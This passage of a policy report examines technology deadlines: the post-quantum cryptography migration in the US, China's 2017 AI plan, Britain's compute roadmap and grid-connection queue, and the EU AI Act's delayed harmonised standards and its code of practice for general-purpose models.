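| 2031 | Secret for 1 year | Readable at once |
| 2036 | Secret for 6 years | Secret for 1 year |
| 2046 | Secret for 16 years | Secret for 11 years |

A diplomatic cable that has to stay secret for 25 years is unsafe in every row.

The rule treats *z* as known, but *z* is uncertain. Planners can still use the rule by estimating how likely a breach is and how much it would cost. Suppose finishing a year earlier would cost an agency an extra $10 million, and an attacker reading that year's traffic would cost it $200 million. Finishing earlier is worthwhile if the chance of that breach is more than 5%. The agency can therefore justify an early deadline without predicting the year the machine arrives, even if it thinks the machine will probably come late.

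### How the deadlines fit together

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets encryption standards for the US government. In August 2024, after a process that took about ten years and included a public competition in which cryptographers proposed new methods and tried to break each other's, NIST published three standards for post-quantum cryptography. These methods run on ordinary computers but use mathematical problems that experts believe even a quantum computer could not solve in a useful time. One standard covers key establishment and the other two cover signatures.

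President Biden set the 2035 goal in a national security memorandum in May 2022, more than two years before agencies had a finished standard to adopt. NIST used the same year in its draft timetable of November 2024. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) is the final version, published in October 2026. NIST will deprecate the old methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Agencies can keep using a deprecated method at their own risk, and the five-year gap gives low-risk systems and older equipment more time. Switching to longer keys doesn't avoid the deprecation, which covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, according to Ivezic (*NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026).

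In June 2026 President Trump brought the date forward for the most important civilian systems. His order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives agencies until the end of 2030 to replace key establishment on these systems and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures. Two days later Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to get there. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, divided the work into phases:

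| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | List the encryption in use, assess the risks and plan |
| 2027–2028 | Run pilots and replace encryption on some priority systems |
| 2028–2030 | Replace key establishment on all priority systems |
| 2031 | Replace signatures on all priority systems |
| By 2035 | Finish the remaining systems, depending on risk and on what suppliers sell |

These dates don't apply to military and intelligence systems, for which the National Security Agency sets separate purchasing requirements. The order also directs American officials to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms. Coker reports that Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan have milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems. Australia plans to complete its whole transition by 2030, according to the mobile industry association GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country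 and Region*, while Belgium was still expecting a national strategy in 2026. The European Union also has its own roadmap.

NIST estimates that replacing the old encryption methods everywhere they are used could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from the 2024 standards, the work would finish between 2034 and 2044, so even the 2035 goal requires nearly the fastest pace in NIST's estimate.

### Guidance and purchasing

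Outside the government, NIST's timetable is only guidance. A bank or carmaker can use it to plan, but faces no penalty from NIST for ignoring it. Federal agencies have to follow NIST's standards and the president's order. But the order depends on Congress providing the money, and nobody can go to court to enforce it.

The government has more influence over companies that want its business. The order told the officials who write federal purchasing rules to propose, by 19 December 2026, a rule requiring covered contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the new encryption, by the end of 2030. A network equipment maker that misses the 2030 deadline could lose a large customer. An earlier order, from June 2025, required a list of product categories in which agencies should buy only products with post-quantum encryption, as Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*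 explains.

Purchasing also helps with the coordination problem. Suppliers have little reason to add new encryption before customers ask for it, and customers can't switch until someone sells it. A large buyer that announces what it will buy and when gives suppliers a reason to start. Makers of equipment for 450-millimetre wafers never had this assurance. Suppliers may also find it cheaper to sell everyone the same version, so federal requirements can affect what they sell to customers who aren't bound by them.

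A purchasing rule does little about equipment that agencies already own, and Vought told them to prioritise replacing or retiring systems that cannot run the new encryption. New products can also be delayed because NIST's validation programme has to test encryption modules, though the order tells NIST to speed this up. The main purchasing rule is not yet final, so it is too early to find contracts in which it changed what a supplier sold.

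### Progress by late 2026

The web has moved fastest. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported that the share of human web traffic with post-quantum encryption rose from 29% to about half during 2025, according to InfoQ (2025). Across all requests, including those from bots, the share rose from 32% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57% a year later, according to Cloudflare figures in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

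Government deadlines do not explain most of this growth. Cloudflare turned the new encryption on by default in October 2022, and heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid rise since then to browser updates. More than half of traffic already used the new encryption before President Trump signed the 2026 order. NIST's competition probably did more than its deadlines, because a browser and a server can use a new method only if both support it. Once a few browser makers and network companies had settled on a method, they could protect billions of connections without their users doing anything.

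The traffic figures also make the transition look more complete than it is. They cover only key establishment, so a connection can count as protected while the website still proves its identity with a signature that isn't quantum-resistant. They also cover only part of the route, since Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* charts the websites' own servers separately.

Progress inside the US government is much slower. A 2022 White House memo told agencies to list their vulnerable encryption every year, estimate the cost of replacing it and test the new methods. GAO checked 24 agencies and found that none had fully done all three tasks. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) adds that only one agency had fully done any of them, and it had completed just one. Most of the lists left out some of the agencies' most important systems,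 whose encryption is due to be replaced by 2030.

Agencies told the auditors that they lacked cryptography experts, automated tools and a process for keeping the lists up to date. One department had more than 4 million devices on its unclassified networks. The White House cyber office replied that it had always expected the lists to become more detailed each year. The audit ended in September 2025, so agencies may have improved since, and their new plans were due in October 2026. But the results are a poor sign for the 2030 deadline, because agencies had been under instructions for almost three years and most still did not know everything they had to replace. NIST warned in October that the deadlines "leave little margin".

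Some equipment is slow to switch to new encryption for technical reasons. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, lists a common RSA signature at 384 bytes and one of the new signatures at 2,420. The difference hardly matters on a broadband connection, but over a radio signal that carried 50 bits per second, the new signature would take about six and a half minutes to send, compared with about one minute for the RSA signature. Regenscheid expects larger signatures to cause significant problems for satellite navigation and for cars that send each other warnings. A purchasing deadline cannot solve this unless engineers find shorter signatures or a way to send fewer of them.

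### New results and earlier dates

A forecast of when a quantum computer will break encryption depends on how many qubits engineers can build and how many an attack needs. Researchers can reduce the number needed without building anything. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, has published estimates of the size of the machine needed to break RSA, and the later estimate was far smaller than the earlier one.

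A cut like this can bring the danger forward by years. If engineers double the number of qubits they can build every *d* years, and a better method needs only 1/*k* as many, the attack becomes possible sooner by

*d* × log₂ *k* years.

With a doubling every two years, a 16-fold cut equals four doublings and brings the attack forward by eight years. The real calculation also depends on error rates and running time. Still, a new paper can shorten *z* by years as soon as it is published, while *y* depends on how fast people can replace millions of devices.

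Both governments and companies have responded to this pressure, but the companies have moved further. The United States moved the deadlines for its priority systems up to 2030 and 2031 and left the rest at 2035. NIST also kept 2030 and 2035 in its final timetable. By then, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare had chosen 2029 for everything. Cloudflare attributed its choice to advances in quantum hardware and software, in a post listed on Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. On 3 December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) moved its date again, to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

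Cloudflare published a date, changed it and gave its reason, which is evidence that much of the chip roadmap's history lacks. It shows that new research changed the company's plan, but not that the government's dates did. Companies can also change course more easily than the government, since they control much of their own software and don't need Congress to pay for the work. Cloudflare sells security services and benefits when customers feel urgency, but missing a date it had chosen so publicly would also embarrass it.

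AI research has also raised questions about the replacement encryption. Anthropic published new mathematics on the lattice problems that protect NIST's main new standards. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the new encryption remains safe against attacks based on this work, because they would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. But nobody has proved that the encryption will always be safe, and a country that rushed to adopt a method that later failed would have to replace everything twice.

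Planners have some protection against this. One of the 2024 signature standards does not rely on lattices, and NIST has chosen another method for key establishment as a backup. Agencies can also combine old and new encryption so that an attacker has to break both. This protects against a flaw in the new method only until a quantum computer can break the old one, and it adds cost and complexity. Vought also told agencies to build systems that let them change the encryption without replacing everything else. This may be the most useful instruction in the plan, because it reduces *y* for the next replacement as well.

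### Mosca's rule and dangerous AI

The same rule applies when safeguards have to be ready before an AI model gains a dangerous ability. Here *y* is the time needed to develop and install the safeguards, and *z* is the time until the ability appears. If the safeguards take three years and the ability arrives in two, there is a year without protection. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, there is also an equivalent of *x*, because the developer cannot take the weights back. The safeguards have to hold for as long as people keep copies, including against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

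But the agencies replacing their encryption know what to install. Cryptographers spent years attacking the candidate algorithms before NIST approved any, so the agencies now mostly need money, staff and equipment. Nobody has tested safeguards for the most dangerous abilities that AI models might gain as thoroughly, which makes *y* very hard to estimate. A deadline for AI safeguards could arrive before anyone has agreed on what to install. Europe already has this problem because its AI standards are late.

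An AI developer whose safeguards are late can delay its own next model and so increase *z*, although its rivals may not delay theirs. A hospital or tax office that is late in replacing its encryption can't make quantum engineers wait, so it can only reduce *y*. Some organisations do work on both sides of the quantum problem. Google and Microsoft build quantum computers as well as defending against them, and the White House issued a second order on the same day to promote quantum innovation (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing*). But most of the organisations that have to replace their encryption gain nothing from bringing the threat closer, whereas an AI developer may earn a great deal by reaching a dangerous ability first.

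This also affects whether to set a date or a condition for acting. Replacing encryption takes years, and attackers can already record traffic to decrypt later, so planners could not wait until a quantum computer reached a certain size. They had to set calendar dates and accept that the dates might be wrong. An AI developer can use a condition, such as a test result that stops further training until a safeguard works, as some proposals for safety milestones recommend. This works only if the test detects the relevant ability in time and the developer actually stops.

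## National plans for AI and computing power in China and Britain

In 2017 China's government published a plan to gain a leading place in AI, and Britain's did the same in 2025. This goal is less specific than replacing encryption, but both plans attached figures and dates to it. Chinese companies have since come close to the frontier, although it is hard to show that the plan caused this. Britain is less than a year and a half into its plan, and a shortage of grid connections already threatens the largest part of it.

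### China's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The table lists its main goals, from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | In step with the most advanced countries | World-leading in some technologies and applications | World's primary centre of AI innovation |
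| Core AI industry (yuan) | Over 150 billion | Over 400 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| Related industries (yuan) | Over 1 trillion | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Law and safety | First rules and ethical norms in some areas | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security | More comprehensive laws and norms |

The targets for the core industry imply growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from then to 2030, when the target is about $145 billion at the 2022 exchange rate. The targets for related industries are nearly seven times as large as those for the core industry in 2020, more than twelve times in 2025 and ten times in 2030. They are also more loosely defined. A carmaker or hospital that uses AI could count as related, so officials can get much closer to the target by choosing which organisations to include.

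The State Council's plan listed several areas of research, such as learning from big data and cooperation between humans and machines, and left companies to choose their own technologies. It thus avoided the main mistake of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had committed to one technical route. The goals did not have to change when large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, later came to dominate the field. But this flexibility made the plan vague. From a goal such as "major breakthroughs in basic theories", a supplier can't work out what to build, or a laboratory what to finish first. Although it sets dates, much of the plan is closer to a strategy paper than to a technology roadmap.

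### Did the plan move money?

The plan's chapter on resources has no total budget. The State Council told ministries to draw on existing funds, laboratories and research programmes, to add one new group of major AI projects, and to attract private investors. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own action plan for 2018–2020, with some concrete measures of progress, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. The science ministry picked companies to lead fields, including Baidu for self-driving cars and Alibaba for city management. Provinces also drew up their own AI plans.

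Officials clearly acted on the plan, but that doesn't show that it increased China's spending on AI. The government already had a three-year AI plan from 2016, which CSET translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), written within two weeks of the State Council's announcement, describes a surge of private investment, with start-ups filling investors' schedules. This boom was already under way when the plan came out, so the plan cannot have caused it.

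The plan may still have made the boom larger or longer. Local officials learn from a State Council plan what their superiors want, and investors gain confidence that the government is unlikely to turn against the industry. But such a plan also gives provinces a reason to relabel existing spending. After July 2017, a province that was already paying for factory robots or a data centre could report them as AI without spending anything extra. Totals for "AI spending" may therefore include both new and relabelled spending. To separate them, researchers would have to compare what provinces funded before and after the plan, project by project. The safest conclusion is that the plan encouraged an existing boom by an unknown amount.

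### China's position in 2025 and 2026

Chinese companies met the 2025 goal of leading the world in some technologies, but this was an easy target because the State Council already counted China as a world leader in voice and visual recognition in 2017. Comparing Chinese models with the frontier is a harder test. In late 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, but they trail the strongest models, which are American, by some months. This roughly meets the State Council's 2020 goal of being in step with the leaders, but still falls short of its goal for 2030.

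Chips probably explain part of the gap. The planners listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, but they expected to fix this while trade and investment stayed open, and did not plan for a foreign government cutting off the supply. They encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign companies and open research centres abroad, and they invited foreign companies to do research in China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, so Chinese developers have had fewer or weaker chips. The controls have also brought Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, the dominant American supplier. American policy has probably shaped China's supply of compute more than any target in the 2017 plan.

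In 2025 China's State Council launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and the five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues it. This shifts the emphasis from inventing AI to using it, which suits a country with good models and a limited supply of chips.

China has made slower progress on its AI safety goals than on its AI industry. The State Council wanted the first AI laws by 2025, along with a platform for testing AI products and a system for certifying them. It also wanted supervision of the whole process, from the design of an algorithm to the use of its results. Its main concerns were jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. China has since regulated particular services, such as public chatbots. But on 3 November 2026 the national planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for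 the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. The second promise closely resembles the supervision the State Council called for nine years earlier. The State Council gave the industry goals a figure for each date but gave the safety goals none, so officials could fall behind on safety without missing a numerical target.

### Britain's Compute Roadmap

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, published in July 2025, covers public machines for researchers and private data centres separately. Ministers promised up to £2 billion for the public machines by 2030. More than £1 billion of this would expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for universities, companies and public bodies, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Up to £750 million would pay for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in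 early 2027, for scientific modelling as well as AI.

A twentyfold expansion in five years means growth of about 82% a year. But the planners expected demand for compute at the frontier of AI to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If both happened, Britain's public compute would fall by a factor of 500 relative to that demand. The machines can help researchers study and use AI, but they will not give British universities as much compute as frontier developers.

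The government forecast that Britain would need private data centres with at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of capacity suited to AI by 2030, three times what it had. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. Nobody is responsible for meeting this forecast, although it soon came to serve as a target. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it a target in *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, published the same month, and judged that Britain was unlikely to reach it at the current pace of construction. To speed up construction, ministers would designate AI growth zones, where developers get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. They wanted several zones of at least 500 megawatts (MW) each by 2030, and one of more than 1 GW.

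British planners, like their Chinese counterparts, justified their plan by pointing to competition from other countries. China's State Council wrote in 2017 that developed countries were publishing AI plans and trying to seize the initiative. The British roadmap cites public investments by the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates in a section headed "A global race". As in the 1980s, each government can use the others' plans to argue for spending more.

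### What Britain had built by late 2026

The AI Research Resource's reported capacity was the same in April 2026 as in July 2025. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), put it at about 5,448 chips at Isambard-AI in Bristol and 1,024 at Dawn in Cambridge. In January the government had committed to increasing Cambridge's capacity sixfold by spring, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The April count may leave out a separate new machine there. The roadmap also schedules about three quarters of the expansion money for 2027 onwards, so the lack of growth over nine months does not mean the plan has failed. But if the government added nothing before 2027, capacity would have to more than double every year to reach the target by the end of 2030.

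The government published a first evaluation of the programme on 30 November 2026. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, describes it as covering the set-up and early operation of the two machines. The evaluation came too early to show whether the expansion is worthwhile, but later evaluators can use it as a baseline from before most of the money arrived.

The Edinburgh machine is late. Labour ministers and their predecessors had argued at length over whether anyone had set aside money for it. The National Audit Office, which audits Britain's public spending, reported on 13 March 2026 that progress had been too slow and that the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, would close 13 months before its replacement was ready (*UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags*). ARCHER2 was still running then, so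 a 13-month gap means the new machine cannot be ready before mid-April 2027, which rules out "early 2027". EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine, announced in *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) that builders had completed the building's frame in September 2026. The roadmap promised stable funding to prevent this kind of gap, but this one was probably already unavoidable when the roadmap was published, since avoiding it would have meant ordering the machine well before July 2025.

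The British government has designated five AI growth zones, in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire. By January 2026 it had reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment in them, but Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes that this is mainly commitments and forecasts. A data-centre company in Lanarkshire has raised £300 million to expand one site and build another, and the cloud company Nebius has agreed to install AI hardware in south Wales. In the north-east, however, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project. Asked about the pause, Narayan (2026) replied in *AI Growth Zones* that one of the sites was talking to other customers and that the programme did not depend on any single investor.

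Planning records show little sign that the zones have sped up planning activity. The council area around Culham, the first zone, granted one relevant permission in 2025, after five in 2024 and eight in 2023, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. North Tyneside granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects had entered the system before the area became a zone. These numbers are small and cover only one year of change, so they are weak evidence either way. The North Tyneside figures do show that a zone can be credited with projects that were already coming, as with the relabelling in China.

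The biggest setback came outside the zones. In September 2025 Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, announced a data centre at Loughton, near London, with Microsoft as its main customer. It was to hold 23,040 Nvidia chips and open in early 2027, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). That is more than three times as many as in the whole AI Research Resource. The site would start at 50 MW and could grow to 90 MW, as much electricity as about 315,000 homes use, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Then the local network company warned that the power might not be available until the 2030s, and in October 2026 Microsoft pulled out. Dina's *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (2026) notes that the newspaper that broke the story gave no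 reason for the decision, though the lack of electricity is an obvious one. Nscale is looking for other sources of power for the site.

### The queue for electricity

Loughton's problem is common. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the capacity promised to customers waiting for a grid connection rose from 41 GW to 125 GW, according to the energy regulator Ofgem. Data centres account for about 73 GW of this. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports Ofgem's estimate that there are 315 such data centre projects. Only about 2 GW of data centres have a connection, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026).

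Britain would reach its 6 GW if about one-eighteenth of the capacity in the grid connection queue were built by 2030. There are enough proposals, but network companies cannot tell which are serious, and speculative projects hold places that others could use. In July 2026 Ofgem proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which developers would get back when they connect and lose if they drop out.

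The fee works like the penalty in the earlier race example. At the lowest rate, a 500 MW project would put down about £119 million. A developer with a 10% chance of building would expect to lose about £107 million by joining the queue (0.9 × 119), while one with a 90% chance would expect to lose about £12 million. Most speculators would therefore leave, while serious developers would stay. Ofgem also wants developers to prove at set milestones that they have finance and are buying equipment. It says earlier queue reforms have brought forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years. If that estimate is right, managing the queue has sped up construction more than anything traceable to the 6 GW forecast.

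### Public and private money

Ofgem's lowest fee equals about 2.5% of an average project's cost, which implies a cost of £9.5 million per megawatt. At that price, expanding capacity from 2 to 6 GW would cost about £38 billion, 19 times the government's £2 billion for public compute. If developers spent all of the £28.2 billion forecast for the growth zones, they would build about 3 of the 4 GW needed.

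Individual companies now outspend the whole British programme. Dina reports that Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to spend $45 billion with Nscale over six years. The British programme's £2 billion is a fifteenth of that, even at $1.50 to the pound. By the UK government's count, the largest cloud companies committed more than $300 billion to compute in 2025. Public money can still pay for things that companies have little reason to fund, such as time on large machines for academics. But it is far too small to set the pace of frontier AI, and Britain's planners accepted that private companies would build the vast majority of the country's computing capacity.

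The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double their current use. Even if Britain reached the six gigawatts its planners forecast and ran them continuously, its data centres would use 53 terawatt-hours a year, about a twentieth of the world total.

### Which shortages a shared plan could ease

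According to the agency, slow grid connections are holding back data centres, as are shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). A shared plan helps most with things that take years to build and are useless unless someone else also invests.

Grid connections fit this description best. Data centres in Britain wait up to eight years for one, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). A project that joined the queue when the roadmap came out could wait until 2033, three years too late for the 2030 forecast. If the building takes two years, the developer won't start until six years into the wait, but the network company won't reinforce its lines until it is confident that the developer will come. A plan that fixes the sites early lets both begin. If the planners choose badly,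 electricity customers may pay for lines that nobody uses, so a commitment fee is a useful addition to a list of sites. Growth zones can also avoid the wait by reusing old connections, such as the one at Culham left by a large fusion experiment that closed. Culham's thin planning record suggests that power alone is not enough. According to Data Centre Review's analysis, developers may also be waiting for firmer policy and customers before they pay for planning applications.

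Memory and packaging plants also take years to build, but British planners have almost no influence over the companies that own them. The largest buyers can deal directly with the few suppliers, just as the last leading chipmakers could talk to theirs without a public roadmap. In China, by contrast, American controls have pushed chip designers, memory makers and equipment suppliers to rely on one another, and each has reason to hold back if the others may be late. This is much like the coordination problem American chipmakers had in the early 1990s, so a detailed industry roadmap could do more in China now than the 2017 plan did.

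Plans for AI hardware also go out of date quickly. The chip industry updated its tables every year, but Britain's planners scheduled their full revision for 2030, when their main targets fall due.

### Access without safety conditions

Neither government makes access to compute depend on safety. Britain comes closest, by reserving part of the AI Research Resource for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. This gives the institute a dependable supply of compute for its evaluations but imposes no requirements on anyone else. Officials choose other users by national priority, likely impact and the quality of their plans. The machines have to meet security and sustainability requirements, but a company can take space in a growth zone without publishing a safety framework or letting the institute test its models. China's State Council called for AI products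 to undergo testing and certification, but did not make either a condition of research funding or of using its computing centres.

Under Ofgem's milestones, a developer would keep its place in the queue only by producing evidence on time. Ministers could similarly require evidence of safety testing before giving a project priority, but they have little incentive to do so. Microsoft and OpenAI have already backed away from British projects without facing such a condition, and a company that disliked it could build in another country. Britain accounts for at most a twentieth of the world's data-centre electricity use, so it could deny a developer a convenient site but could not stop it from training a model elsewhere. The condition would have more effect if the countries with most of the world's compute adopted it together.

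## Europe's timetable for AI standards

The European Union, unlike China or Britain, has a general AI law with safety duties and fines. Technical standards showing companies how to comply were due 16 months before the law's main rules were to take effect. The standards were late, and in 2026 legislators postponed the rules. A voluntary code for general-purpose AI models took less than a year to write and was only two months late.

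### How following a standard counts as obeying the law

The AI Act, published in July 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police, are high-risk because of how people use them. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. But the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for, say, hiring software.

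Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained this division in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard from one of the recognised European standards bodies, whose experts write it. If the Commission finds that the standard matches the law, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the listed standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

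Companies may comply without following a standard, but they have to persuade the regulator that their method is good enough. A small company without a legal department has the most to lose if there is no standard.

### The missed deadlines

In June 2021 two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the committee's presentation to national officials, lists the main tasks as an overall framework for trustworthy AI, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements). Other standards would cover datasets, bias and computer vision.

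| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | First deadline passes |
| June 2025 | Commission issues a new request |
| October 2025 | Quality management draft goes out for comment |
| May 2026 | Risk management draft goes out for comment |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the quality management standard |
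| August 2026 | Second deadline passes |

Sources give two different dates for the second deadline, and the committee missed both. The committee's presentation gives August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, which would have left only two months after the new request.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard on 30 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it came into force on 14 October, which may be when the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only from the date of that listing. The Parliament's researchers found that the other requested standards were still in development in October.

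Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 documents that JTC 21 has published and 35 in development. This count makes the committee's progress look better, but the published documents include a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists and background reports on subjects such as environmentally sustainable AI.

The quality management standard took nine months from the start of public comment to publication. At that pace, the risk management standard would come out in about February 2027. The Commission would then have to review it, and companies implement it, before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. That is possible, but it leaves little time for a second round of drafting.

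### Why the standards were late

The committee started writing standards for a law that legislators were still changing. The first deadline came 23 months after the first request but only nine months after the EU published the final Act.

The committee's decisions also require consensus among organisations from more than 20 countries, including businesses of all sizes, researchers, consumer groups and campaigners. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that once a draft is ready, national standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment. The committee then has to deal with the comments, and normally holds another vote before publication.

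JTC 21 attracted plenty of experts, but many had never drafted a standard. Most take part as volunteers or on their employers' time, so the committee can't order them to work faster. The Commission couldn't speed up the work by writing the standards itself, because its seven officials were registered as observers, who advised on the law but could not draft or vote.

The hardest problem was turning rights into tests. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that makes no mistakes will shortlist 50 men and 30 women, and fail a test that requires equal shortlisting rates. If it shortlists 40 of each, it passes that test but has to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. Engineers can measure both results precisely, but those measurements don't determine which one the law should require. The count of 30 qualified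 women may also be too low if the definition of "qualified" is unfair.

The draft risk management standard leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. *AI Risk Management*, a summary by the German standards body DIN, says that companies must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore follow the same standard and accept different levels of risk. Quality management probably came first because people can agree on who should keep records and approve changes without agreeing on how much discrimination or danger is too much.

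By autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC were cutting steps to speed up work on AI standards. A trade-union newsletter, ETUC (2025), reports that they postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested and asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if national bodies had supported it in the first vote. Comments from the first round would then wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). These measures save months, but they give newcomers, such as consumer groups, less influence over the first edition.

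### How the law's dates moved

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start when standards and other support were available, rather than on a fixed date, as ETUC (2025) reported. This would have given the people writing the standards some control over when the rules applied, and some of them work for companies that benefit from delay.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones two sets of AI rules to fixed dates. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of rules would have applied.

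The delay also permanently exempts some products. The high-risk rules don't cover a type of system that is already on the market when they start to apply, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Hiring software that first goes on sale in November 2027 would have had to comply under the original date, but it can now stay on sale unchanged without ever meeting the rules. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

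In most of the earlier cases, it is hard to show that a plan changed what anyone did. Here, legislators wrote in the law that late standards were a reason for moving the dates, so a missed milestone clearly affected policy. Late standards were not the only reason. Legislators also wanted to reduce the burden on European companies, and national governments were late in setting up their regulators. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

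Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gave the EU more time and left the AI Act's excessive demands in place. It may also make companies less likely to prepare for the next deadline, because those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, while those that waited lost nothing.

### A quicker code for general-purpose models

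The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The EU used a code of practice for these rules. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from companies, academics and campaigners. The code was due in May 2025 and came out in July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

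The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk". Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework and decide in advance which risks they will not accept. They test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and loss of human control, often with outside evaluators. They also agree to protect the model from theft, send the Commission's AI Office a safety report when they release it, and report serious incidents.

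The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer can point to it as evidence of compliance, but is not presumed to comply. The underlying duties are still compulsory, so Meta has to meet them another way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By the rule for races given earlier, a penalty deters cheating only if its size times the chance of paying it exceeds the gain. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most €300 million. If it could gain €100 million by skipping safety work, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were more than one in three.

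The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

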